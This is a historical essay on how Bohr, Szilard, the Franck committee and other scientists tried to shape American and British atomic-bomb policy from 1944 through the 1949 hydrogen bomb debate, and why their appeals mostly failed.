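Churchill stayed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, on September 18 and 19, 1944. Roosevelt kept no minutes, but the two men initialed a three-clause aide-mémoire, or written note of what they had agreed, under the name "Tube Alloys," the British code name for the bomb project. Its text survives as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944).

1. They did not accept "the suggestion that the world should be informed" with a view to an international agreement on the bomb's control and use. The matter would stay in the utmost secrecy. Once a bomb existed, the two governments might "perhaps, after mature consideration" use it on Japan, with a warning that more attacks would follow until Japan gave in.
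2. Full collaboration between the two governments, for military and commercial purposes, would continue after the defeat of Japan unless both agreed to end it.
3. Enquiries should be made about Bohr's activities, and steps taken to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

Sources date the agreement to either September 18 or 19. The typed heading gives the 18th, but the copy Churchill later supplied to the Americans, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, has a marginal note, "actually 19th", initialed by his secretary John Martin. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the visit cites Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, who also put the atomic discussion on the 19th. The 19th is probably right. The State Department's printed text of the agreement replaces the clause about Bohr with a row of dots.

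Oppenheimer thought the first clause rested on a total misunderstanding, since Bohr had never proposed to inform the world. Roosevelt may have misunderstood, but Churchill had already rejected the actual proposal in March, when he commented on Anderson's memorandum, which asked for an approach to the Russians rather than a public announcement.

The clause about Bohr is odd in such an important document. The historian Septimus Paul attributes it to impulsive drafting. Hymans suspects that Churchill had guessed who was backing Bohr and chose to attack him rather than confront his own senior advisers. The evidence doesn't show which of them is right, but Anderson's group did stop promoting the idea.

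Bush and Cherwell still defended Bohr personally when Roosevelt called Bush to the White House on September 22, with Cherwell and Leahy also present. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that the president wanted to know how much of the project Bohr had seen, whether people trusted him and how Frankfurter knew about the bomb at all. Cherwell recounted Bohr's escape, and Bush described how carefully the Americans had made sure Bohr was discreet before showing him anything. Both men said that he was an important physicist who had contributed to the work. Cherwell also said that Bohr had insisted on seeing Churchill, but did not mention his own part in arranging the meeting. The next day General Groves agreed with Bush that there was little danger of Bohr being indiscreet. Cherwell also wrote to Churchill in Bohr's defense, with help from Halifax and Campbell.

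Bohr came to no personal harm, but he never saw Roosevelt again. He also wanted to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but could not. When he wished to return from England to the United States in July 1945, British officials cited difficulties with his flight. Anderson had already decided to keep him in London until after the bomb had been used.

### Bush and Conant argue for international control

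Roosevelt did not show the aide-mémoire to any of his advisers, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. Bush had to guess at the policy from what the president said on September 22. Roosevelt spoke of complete exchange with Britain after the war, on terms that seemed to mean the two countries would use the bomb jointly or not at all. Bush thought such a close partnership, arranged without considering the rest of the world, could badly damage relations with Russia, but he could not say so with Cherwell in the room.

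Bush and his deputy James Conant had already been working on the problem. On September 19, while Churchill was still at Hyde Park, they told Stimson that the government would have to release some information about the project, because a free country could not keep such a secret for long. Bush saw Stimson again after the White House meeting. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) of September 25, Bush reported telling Stimson that if America and Britain tried to keep the bomb to themselves and control the peace of the world, they might drive the Russians into an extraordinary secret effort and bring about a clash in perhaps 20 years. Stimson agreed that they should study an international agreement including every country, but he doubted that anyone could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to explain it. He accepted Bush's offer of a brief paper, if only to complete the record.

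Bush and Conant finished their paper on September 30. They estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years, and they proposed a free exchange of all scientific information under an international organization with access to laboratories, factories and military sites everywhere. According to Burr's summary in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), they also warned of hydrogen bombs. Neither Bush nor Stimson ever sent the paper to Roosevelt. In October, Bush and Conant also began working on the control of biological weapons. The blog post *Biological warfare Vannevar Bush's entering wedge* (2012) describes this as a way to test openly the kind of rules they had in mind for the bomb.

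The proposal closely resembled Bohr's but seems to have been independent of it. Bush told Roosevelt that nearly everything should be disclosed when the war ended or the bomb was used, but Bohr thought that by then it would be too late to approach the Russians as allies.

### Why the appeals failed

Bohr was hard to understand. Groves traveled to Los Alamos with him by train and was limping the next morning. When Oppenheimer asked what was wrong, Groves answered that he had been listening to Bohr. Bohr's lack of clarity led Bush to believe that he wanted to disclose the project at once, use the bomb as a threat against Germany, and let Britain and America keep the peace by controlling the bomb, which is close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted. But a clearer speaker would probably have fared no better in London. Anderson wrote plainly and had Churchill's respect, yet Churchill had turned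 him down twice before meeting Bohr.

Churchill's policy was by far the largest obstacle. Hymans argues that he saw the joint project mainly as a step towards a permanent union of Britain and the United States, and did not grasp until July 1945 how much the bomb would change. When he approved the British project in 1941, he remarked that he was quite content with existing explosives. But according to the Department of Energy's account, Churchill warned Bush before the Quebec Agreement that Germany or Russia might win the race and use the weapon for blackmail, which makes Hymans's argument hard to accept in full. Churchill did not change his policy, and in early 1945 he rejected even a proposal to assure newly liberated France of fair treatment in atomic matters. His policy also bound the Americans, because the Quebec Agreement required British consent before they told anyone else. Bohr could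 therefore have failed even if he had fully persuaded Roosevelt.

It isn't clear that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt at all. The president had encouraged Frankfurter in the spring and Bohr in August, but in September he signed Churchill's paper at Hyde Park. Roosevelt said he had professed ignorance when Frankfurter raised the subject, whereas Frankfurter had come away believing that it weighed heavily on him. A few days after the Hyde Park meeting, Roosevelt asked Bush whether the United States should use the bomb on the Japanese or only threaten them with it after a full-scale test at home. Bush replied that they could decide later, and Roosevelt agreed. That same week, Stimson complained that in other cases the president had negotiated without listening to his advisers. Roosevelt was agreeable to most visitors, and Bohr probably mistook good manners for a commitment. Roosevelt may also have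 been more consistent than he seemed. He told Bush at some length that he wanted to keep the British Empire strong, and an atomic partnership served that aim.

Anderson advanced Bohr's idea in London as well as anyone could, but nobody in Washington had the job of doing so. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* of September 23, 1944, Bush wrote that he and Conant were "not the normal advisers of the President" on international or postwar questions, and that Roosevelt had never asked them to act as such. Roosevelt's normal advisers had not been consulted. The historian James Hershberg believes that Bohr would have been received more warmly if he had briefed Conant first. Hymans thinks this is probably right, but points out that Churchill insisted on keeping the matter between himself and Roosevelt, so the British had to approach Roosevelt directly.

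By going straight to the president, Bohr missed potential allies. In September 1944 Bush, Conant and Stimson, the three Americans best placed to help him, were all coming round to something like his view, but he had not explained it properly to any of them. Compartmentalization had kept apart people who agreed, and Bohr's route through a judge and a foreign embassy kept them apart a little longer. An American sponsor could have corrected the misunderstandings of his proposal and might at least have got the Bush–Conant paper onto Roosevelt's desk, though the proposal would still have lacked Churchill's consent.

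Bohr's appeals had no visible effect on policy in 1944, and they may have done some harm by linking the idea of international control with a suspected leak. He had more influence on other scientists, including Oppenheimer, who adopted much of his thinking and later helped write the American plan for international control.

### Would telling Stalin have made a difference?

Soviet spies had told Stalin about the Manhattan Project well before any Western leader mentioned it to him. According to one short history, *The Manhattan Project*, the Russians had been aware of the project since 1942, and Bohr knew they were. In Oppenheimer's more cautious account, Bohr only guessed at Soviet interest from Kapitza's letter.

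Soviet spying weakens the main objection to Bohr's plan, that it would give away a secret, because an official message without technical details would have told Stalin little that was new. The message's value would have been as a gesture. Stalin, who knew that his allies had been hiding the project from him for years, might have welcomed their candor or concluded that they wanted something. A solemn approach from Roosevelt in 1944 could also have led Stalin to order his crash program a year sooner than he did.

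The Allies eventually did nearly what Bohr had warned against. On July 22, 1945, after reading the report of the first atomic test, Churchill dropped his objection to telling the Russians. The State Department's *Editor's Note* on the Potsdam conference reproduces an account of the conversation, in which he was now inclined to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations. Two days later President Truman mentioned to Stalin a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman did not bring up control, and Stalin answered that he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. This was not a trial of Bohr's proposal, because it came after the test and offered Stalin nothing.

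Oppenheimer admired Bohr but said he knew of nothing in Stalin's behavior that gave "any shred of hope". He added that Bohr had meant to change the situation, not to predict how Stalin would act in the existing one. Bohr once jokingly called this another experimental arrangement. The plan depended on Soviet inspection, and Stalin would probably have refused that in 1944 too. The better argument for trying is that an early refusal would have done the Allies very little harm.

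### Bohr's open letter of 1950

Bohr made all these appeals in private. After they failed, Einstein suggested that the two of them alert leading scientists they knew in the important countries. Bohr refused because he felt bound by wartime security rules (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*). He kept to confidential channels for several years after the war, and raised the subject with American officials on visits in 1946 and 1948. In a memorandum of May 1948, he asked the State Department to consider offering the Soviet Union immediate mutual openness, and conceded that the idea might appear utopian. He hoped that George Marshall, by then Secretary of State, would make the offer before the United Nations that year, but Marshall did not.

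On June 9, 1950, sixteen days before the Korean War began, Bohr published an open letter to the United Nations. By then the Soviet Union had tested its bomb, and the United States had decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Bohr quoted at length from his wartime memoranda and argued for an "open world" in which every country's social conditions, technical projects and military preparations would be common knowledge. He said even a joint declaration in favor of openness would help. He no longer relied on statesmen to act on private advice, and called on individuals as well as nations to create a public demand for openness.

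## 1945: Project scientists' appeals before Hiroshima

In 1944 Niels Bohr often came in the morning to the room of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, to hear the BBC news on his radio. Sometimes Bohr stayed to talk about the arms race he foresaw between East and West. Rotblat had thought he was working to prevent a Nazi victory. According to *Rotblat Account*, General Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year it became evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

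The intelligence chief at Los Alamos answered with a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily disprove the conversations reported in it, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless. But he forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Officially, Rotblat was leaving because he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

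Rotblat's resignation neither deprived Los Alamos of a skill it needed nor made his colleagues ask whether they should leave too. The laboratory had many other physicists, and the ban on discussing his reasons kept his colleagues from learning that he had left in protest. Rotblat thought that most of them had no scruples about the work. Of those who did, many wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they debated its use, while others expected it to save American lives or feared for their careers.

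Rotblat did not publish his account of leaving the project until 1985, and it may be too simple. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues the British partly pushed him out. Groves did not want foreign scientists carrying the secret home, and he was quarreling with the British over French physicists who wished to return to Paris. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, so his departure also removed a diplomatic problem. He may have left both for the reasons he gave and because of British pressure. Rotblat, who later helped found the Pugwash conferences, admitted that he had left out personal matters of some importance.

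### Szilard's meeting with Byrnes

Leo Szilard, who worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, the part of the project that had designed the reactors, was trying to reach President Roosevelt when Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945. The White House sent Szilard instead to James Byrnes, a former senator whom Truman was about to make Secretary of State. Germany surrendered on May 8. On May 28 Szilard visited Byrnes at home in South Carolina with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the Chicago laboratory.

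Szilard, quoted by Ord, recalled Byrnes saying that the government had spent two billion dollars on the bomb and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Ord calls this a terrible reason to use the bomb, since the money was gone either way. This is Szilard's account, and he left the meeting dismayed; Byrnes might have remembered it differently. Still, Szilard had made his case in person to one of the men closest to the president, and Byrnes had rejected it.

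### The Interim Committee and its Scientific Panel

Byrnes also sat on the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up that month with Truman's approval. Its other members included Vannevar Bush, James Conant, the physicist Karl Compton and Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy. According to the Nuclear Museum, its official task was to advise on wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research and legislation. That task did not include advising on whether to use the bomb. Groves had already set up a separate Target Committee of officers and scientists, which was choosing cities to bomb. Committee papers published by Burr show that by mid-May it was looking for large urban areas more than three miles across.

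Four physicists advised the Interim Committee as its Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, and Karl Compton's brother Arthur, who directed the Chicago work. They were both senior project scientists and cleared policy advisers. Ord notes that when Bush told the scientists to stay out of policy in 1941, one of his aims was to silence Lawrence and Arthur Compton. The panel gave both men the official channel that Bush had denied them.

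The committee met with the panel on May 31. The agenda included whether to inform the Soviet Union and the problem of "undesirable scientists". The members wanted the greatest possible psychological effect on Japan, and agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses. On June 1, after hearing from executives of the companies that had built and run the project's plants, the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Stimson briefed Truman on June 6.

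### The Franck Report

On June 2, Arthur Compton told his Chicago staff about the committee's conclusions. According to the Energy Department's history on its OSTI website, the laboratory then decided to produce a "second opinion". James Franck, a German refugee with a Nobel Prize in physics, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted most of its report, which the group finished on June 11.

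*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began, as Bohr had, with the claim that the secret could not last, and added that a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. It argued that a larger stockpile would not make the United States safe, because a rival who feared being outgunned might strike first. The only other protection the committee saw was to disperse the country's industry and the people of its big cities. The first Soviet test came a little over four years after the report, close to its estimate of three or four.

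The committee then considered what the United States should do if an international agreement to control the bomb was possible, and if it was not. If an agreement was possible, a surprise attack on Japan could ruin it. Few countries would trust a proposal to ban the bomb from a nation that had built it secretly and used it suddenly. The committee therefore suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations "on the desert or a barren island". The United States could still use it on Japan afterwards, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

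Franck and colleagues thought early use was an even worse idea if an agreement was impossible, because it would give the arms race a "flying start". The United States would gain by building up its stock while its rivals were unsure whether a bomb worked. But a demonstration would also have shown them that it worked, so the argument then supported keeping the bomb secret and not using it at all, which was a lot to ask of a government at war. The committee also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will, since ordinary bombing would already have burned most of its large cities.

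Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. Its cover carried a warning that showing it to an unauthorized person was a crime under the Espionage Act, so the committee could not appeal to Congress or the newspapers if officials ignored it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) doubts that Stimson ever saw it, and cites Rabinowitch's later remark that a "soundproof wall" seemed to surround the scientists. Before allowing the report to be published in 1946, officials inked out a whole sentence next to the explanation that the bomb had been built so fast out of fear of Germany, and softened a plea not to leave the decision "to military tacticians alone".

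### The Scientific Panel's answer

The Interim Committee had asked its panel of four physicists whether a demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender without a lethal attack. The panel replied on June 16, five days after the Franck committee finished. It reported that scientists disagreed, with some favoring a purely technical demonstration and others an attack designed to bring about surrender. The panel members said their own views were closer to the second group's. They wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (reprinted in Ptak 2008).

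The rest of the report was closer to Franck's and Bohr's views. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) first recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China, before the bomb was used, that the work had made considerable progress, and inviting suggestions for cooperation. The panel also said that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems.

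The panel and the Franck committee judged a demonstration by different standards. Franck and his colleagues wanted to protect the chance of an agreement after the war, so they could have found a demonstration worthwhile even if it failed to impress Tokyo. The panel had to say whether a demonstration would end the war, and its doubts were reasonable. A dud would have been embarrassing, few bombs were available, and nobody could promise that an explosion in a desert would make Japan's generals give in.

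Compartmentalization also limited what the panel could judge. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that its members had known almost nothing about the military situation in Japan and had been told that an invasion was inevitable. Although they had access to the committee, they lacked the intelligence they needed to compare the bomb with other ways of ending the war. The Interim Committee reconsidered the question on June 21 and stood by its recommendation.

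### Bard's dissent

One member of the committee then changed his mind about using the bomb without warning. On June 27, Bard (1945) proposed in *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* that Japan be given two or three days' notice. He thought the Japanese government might be looking for an opportunity to surrender. After the coming conference of the three Allied leaders at Potsdam, American emissaries could meet Japanese representatives on the coast of China, tell them about the Soviet Union's position and the bomb, and pass on whatever assurances Truman cared to give about the emperor. Bard admitted that nobody could estimate the odds of success, and wrote, "The only way to find out is to try it out."

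Unlike Szilard, Bard held high office, knew the committee's reasoning firsthand and could write directly to the Secretary of War. He also asked for less than Franck had, since his plan would have delayed the bomb by days at most. His appeal still had no visible effect. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, also had doubts and had warned on May 29 of the "opprobrium" that might follow a badly considered use of the weapon.

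### The July poll in Chicago

In July, Arthur Compton had Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, poll the staff. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) describes taking the questions by hand to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups. The scientists voted in a single afternoon, and Daniels had every copy of the questions returned and destroyed. He left out two units, and about two thirds of the other academic staff voted.

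| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Hold an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
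| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option was ambiguous. Some voters may have pictured an explosion over an empty bay or a naval base, but an official could have described destroying one city, then pausing to demand surrender, as a military demonstration before full use. Either side could also claim the result, because the first two rows add up to 61 percent for some military action in Japan, while the second, third and fourth add up to 83 percent for some kind of demonstration.

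The poll shows more clearly that few scientists rejected the bomb outright. Eighty-seven percent chose one of the first three options, all of which allowed full use in the end. Only three people chose secrecy without use, the course to which the Franck committee's pessimistic argument led. Arthur Compton sent the results to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, on July 24 and pointed out that he too preferred the most popular option. He had joined the panel in endorsing direct military use in June, but he may have seen no contradiction.

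### The Szilard petition

Szilard had meanwhile begun collecting signatures for a petition. In his first draft, dated July 3, he called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in the present phase of the war (quoted in Mitchell, *The First Nuclear Protest*). He sent it to colleagues at Oak Ridge, where the project separated uranium, and at Los Alamos. In his cover letter, he conceded that the petition was unlikely to change events, but he wanted scientists to put their moral objections on record (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He wrote that people were blaming ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that the scientists would have less excuse for staying silent.

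At Los Alamos the physicist Edward Teller showed the petition to Oppenheimer, who told him that scientists should leave the matter to the politicians, although Oppenheimer had just advised those politicians himself. Nobody at Los Alamos signed. Groves was already looking for grounds to act against Szilard, and on July 4 he wrote to Lord Cherwell, who had defended Bohr the year before. Cherwell could offer nothing incriminating.

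Szilard softened his petition to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17, accepted that atomic attacks might be effective and did not rule them out. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the detailed surrender terms had been made public and Japan, knowing them, had still refused to surrender. It also asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding, and warned that the first nation to use the bomb might "bear the responsibility of opening the door to an era of devastation".

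Seventy people in Chicago, including Szilard, signed the petition. They ranged from Eugene Wigner and Walter Bartky to research assistants and a technician. Of the seven members of the Franck committee, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed, so even the laboratory's critics did not all agree on how to object.

### How the petition was stopped

Szilard could not lawfully mail a secret document to the White House, so he gave the petition to Arthur Compton, who passed it to Nichols on July 24, along with the poll. Nichols sent it to Groves the next day, and Groves kept it until August 1, then forwarded it to Stimson's office. According to the Nuclear Museum, an assistant filed it as "Secret" and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Szilard had met Byrnes seven weeks before the final version existed, which casts doubt on Ord's claim that Byrnes stopped the petition.

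Slow wartime mail only partly explains the petition's delay. Groves wrote a report, dated July 18, on the successful test of July 16 and sent it by courier to Potsdam, where Stimson received it on July 21 and promptly took it to Truman. If the petition had traveled at that speed, Truman would have had it several days before the army issued the order to attack. The same few officers controlled both documents, and they rushed the report they wanted Truman to read while holding the petition until it could have no effect.

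Compartmentalization made such control possible, because the signers could lawfully reach the president only through Groves. Some may have been punished for petitioning him. Officials later listed the signers, marked each as "Important" or "Not Important", and noted when many had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition and its signers' job titles, infers that the army used the lists for retaliation, but no surviving order proves it.

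### Would reading them have changed anything?

R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, wrote in 1946 that Stimson's office had not forwarded the petition because the proper authorities had already settled the question and the president was out of the country. The explanation was self-serving, but the dates support part of it. On July 24 Stimson showed Truman the schedule for the first bombs. The next day Stimson and Marshall issued the order to attack Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki "after about" August 3, as *The Potsdam Proclamation* describes. The Interim Committee had already turned to other business. *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) lists the future research program as the first item at its July 19 meeting.

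What happened to the advice that did reach officials is better evidence of the Chicago petition's chances than the schedule is. Byrnes had heard Szilard in person. The Interim Committee had a summary of the case for a demonstration from physicists it trusted, and rejected the idea. Bard wrote to Stimson, who already favored warning Japan. In a memorandum of July 16 that the U.S. Department of State later printed, Stimson told Truman that this was the "psychological moment" to begin warning Japan. Stimson could not get Japan a warning about the bomb even as Secretary of War, so the petition was unlikely to get one.

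Truman could have thought he had met the petition's main condition. On July 26 the Allies published the Potsdam Declaration, which set out surrender terms and promised Japanese soldiers that they could return home to peaceful lives. Japan's government did not accept it. Ord objects that the declaration, unlike the warning Szilard wanted, did not mention a new kind of weapon. The criticism is fair, but the final petition did not ask for such a warning. Its signers could have complained that the terms left the emperor's future open, and that nobody had shown Truman the moral case they wanted him to weigh.

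Groves blocked the petition, but it would probably have failed even if Truman had read it. Failure was even more likely for the Franck committee's proposal, because decision-makers considered a version of it and rejected it. Its arguments would have had a better chance before the Interim Committee made its recommendation on June 1, when the scientists in Chicago did not yet know what it would conclude.

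### Whether Truman made a decision

Historians disagree about whether there was a decision for the scientists to influence. Stimson's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) gave the official account, in which leaders chose the bomb as the least harmful way to end the war. Groves helped prepare the article, and both men had reputations to protect. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, who are far more critical of the bombing, also think that Truman made "a real decision", choosing between diplomacy and war. If they are right, the scientists' appeals concerned a choice that was still open, and officials who kept arguments from the president may have affected what he chose.

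Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Groves's biographer Robert Norris writes that Truman's part was to decide not to override existing plans. The record of Truman's first full briefing, on April 25, fits this account. Groves wrote in his report that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, and Groves remembered Truman complaining that he did not like to read papers.

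*The Decision to Use the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes historian J. Samuel Walker's middle position that officials took for granted that the bomb would be used and mainly wanted to end the war, but also welcomed the power it would give them over the Soviet Union. Historians also dispute whether officials had good alternatives. *Hiroshima After Sixty Years* (Alperovitz, 2005) quotes Bernstein as judging that Japan would "far more likely than not" have surrendered before the invasion planned for November. But *Hiroshima at 60* (The Wilson Quarterly) reports that Bernstein also rejects the claim that the war could have ended as soon without the bomb.

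Wellerstein's 2025 book goes further. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* summarizes it as arguing that the project no longer needed Truman's input and that he mostly did not act. He did intervene once, when Stimson repeatedly urged him to keep Kyoto, Japan's old capital, off the target list. Groves had wanted to bomb Kyoto first and still described this as interference years later. Stimson succeeded with a narrow request that did not affect the schedule, and he had the authority and access to keep making it.

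Truman may also have misunderstood what he was approving. On July 25 he wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one" and not women and children. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, takes this as an honest mistake, though he says most scholars do not. If he is right, Truman did not know that the bomb would destroy most of a city, which the scientists in Chicago could have told him. Szilard had said so bluntly in his first draft, but he cut the phrase about annihilating cities from the version meant for the president.

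On August 10, the day after the second bomb fell on Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. He said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he did not like killing "all those kids". Groves had just reported that the next bomb would be ready ahead of schedule. Marshall wrote on the report that nobody was to use the bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman could therefore halt the program within a day once he chose to intervene, which makes it harder to call the first attack inevitable. But he intervened only after the destruction of two cities had given him evidence of the weapon's effects that no petition could have provided.

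## 1945–1954: Public campaigning, the hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's removal

After Hiroshima, atomic scientists could publicly say much of what the Franck Report had argued, which the Espionage Act had barred them from publishing. Within a year they had helped to defeat a bill drafted in the War Department and to pass another that put civilians in charge of atomic energy. In 1949 some of the most eminent of them worked secretly within the government to stop the hydrogen bomb. They failed within three months, although they had far more official standing than the Chicago petitioners of 1945.

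### The May–Johnson bill

On October 3, 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted for the Interim Committee. It gave control of atomic energy to nine part-time commissioners and a powerful administrator, let serving officers hold these posts, and set long prison terms for security breaches. May's committee closed its hearings after one day. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence urged Congress to pass the bill, but many of the younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos feared that it would make the army's wartime control permanent. They protested until May allowed a second day of hearings, when Szilard testified against the bill.

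The local groups joined to form what became the Federation of American Scientists, and opened an office in Washington. Its members taught senators some nuclear physics and supplied churches, unions and civic groups with material. In Chicago, Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, helped to found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The scientists also had allies in government. James Newman, a lawyer in a White House agency, thought the bill would make the commission too independent of the president. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, sought and won a special committee on atomic energy, which he chaired. He introduced a rival bill in December, and Truman endorsed it in February 1946. When Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed that a military board review the new commission's work, tens of thousands of people wrote to protest, and Vandenberg settled for a weaker version.

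Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. Five full-time civilian commissioners took over the bomb plants from the army. The law also set up a nine-member General Advisory Committee to advise them "on scientific and technical matters" (quoted in Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*).

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not allow the free exchange of knowledge that many of the scientists had wanted. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered almost everything about making atomic weapons or the materials for them. This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it until the commission released it, and the worst violations could carry the death penalty. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had hardened opinion in Congress in February 1946. The act also created a Military Liaison Committee to represent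 the armed forces and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in Congress, and both later pressed for the hydrogen bomb.

The scientists' protests probably made a difference. May had tried to rush the bill through before anyone could organize against it, and the protests gave its opponents in the White House and the Senate more time. But those opponents had their own reasons for opposing it, and the scientists could hardly have won without them.

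### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, began to prepare an American plan for international control of the bomb. His committee, which included Bush, Conant and Groves, appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Oppenheimer, the only nuclear physicist among them, taught the others the physics and supplied the plan's central idea.

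The report, published in March 1946, proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Countries would keep only safer work, such as research with small quantities of nuclear material. The consultants thought a treaty that simply banned bombs and sent inspectors to check would fail. A country could use the same uranium, plants and skills for power stations or for weapons, so if every country could legally run such plants, inspectors would have to guess at their owners' intentions. Under the proposal, any national uranium mine or separation plant would be a violation in itself, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain little and give the others perhaps a year's warning.

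Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. In June 1946 Baruch added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under his version, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted every country to outlaw the weapon and destroy its stocks first. On December 30 the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

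Baruch's terms, which critics have often blamed, made it easier for the Soviets to refuse. But the plan that Oppenheimer shaped also required Stalin to hand his mines to foreigners, and the first Soviet reactor had started up five days before the vote. Some in Washington also saw little need to hurry. According to the Department of Energy, Groves had expected the Soviets to need twenty years to build a bomb. On July 29, 1949, the UN commission was still passing resolutions over Soviet opposition, one of them by nine votes to two (United Nations, 1949). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb a month later. Oppenheimer had shaped the American offer more than any other outsider, but he had no way to influence Stalin, whose agreement it needed.

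### The campaign for a hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets most of its energy by fusing light atomic nuclei and uses an ordinary atomic bomb to heat them enough to start. The planned fuel, a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, is cheap, so designers could in principle make the explosion as large as they liked. Physicists had known of the possibility since 1942 and called the weapon the Super.

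Few of the scientists involved held a steady view of the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces how Oppenheimer and Fermi recommended research on it during the war, opposed it after Hiroshima, and accepted it again by 1947. In September 1945, they and the rest of the Scientific Panel had agreed they would "prefer defeat in war to victory" won by such a weapon. Edward Teller was the exception and wanted it throughout. Yet by his count, three senior physicists together spent only about eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949.

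The Soviet test ended this neglect. On October 5, 1949, Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, called for an effort on the hydrogen bomb as large, if necessary, as the one that produced the first atomic bomb. He sent his memorandum to McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee, and to a White House official who passed it to Truman. Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez flew to Los Alamos to consult Teller, then went to Washington. Over lunch on October 10, they told McMahon that the Soviets might be ahead and that, for the first time, they feared America could lose a war. When they called on Lilienthal, who now headed the commission, he turned his chair to the window and would not discuss the bomb.

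Strauss had a vote on the commission, but Lawrence, Alvarez and Teller were as much outsiders as the committee that opposed them. The three probably sped up the decision. Galison and Bernstein doubt that anyone had presented the Super directly to Truman before that September. But the Joint Committee had already listed an all-out hydrogen bomb program among its options on September 29, more than a week before McMahon's lunch with Lawrence, so the idea would have reached the president without them.

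### The General Advisory Committee's report

The commission asked its advisory committee whether to pursue the Super. Eight of the nine members, including Conant, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, met in Washington from October 28 to 30, with Oppenheimer in the chair. The absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort but could not conclude that the country should not make it. Oppenheimer had written on October 21 that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. Conant had said that it would be built "over my dead body", and several people who attended the meeting or heard about it afterwards credited him with turning the committee against the Super.

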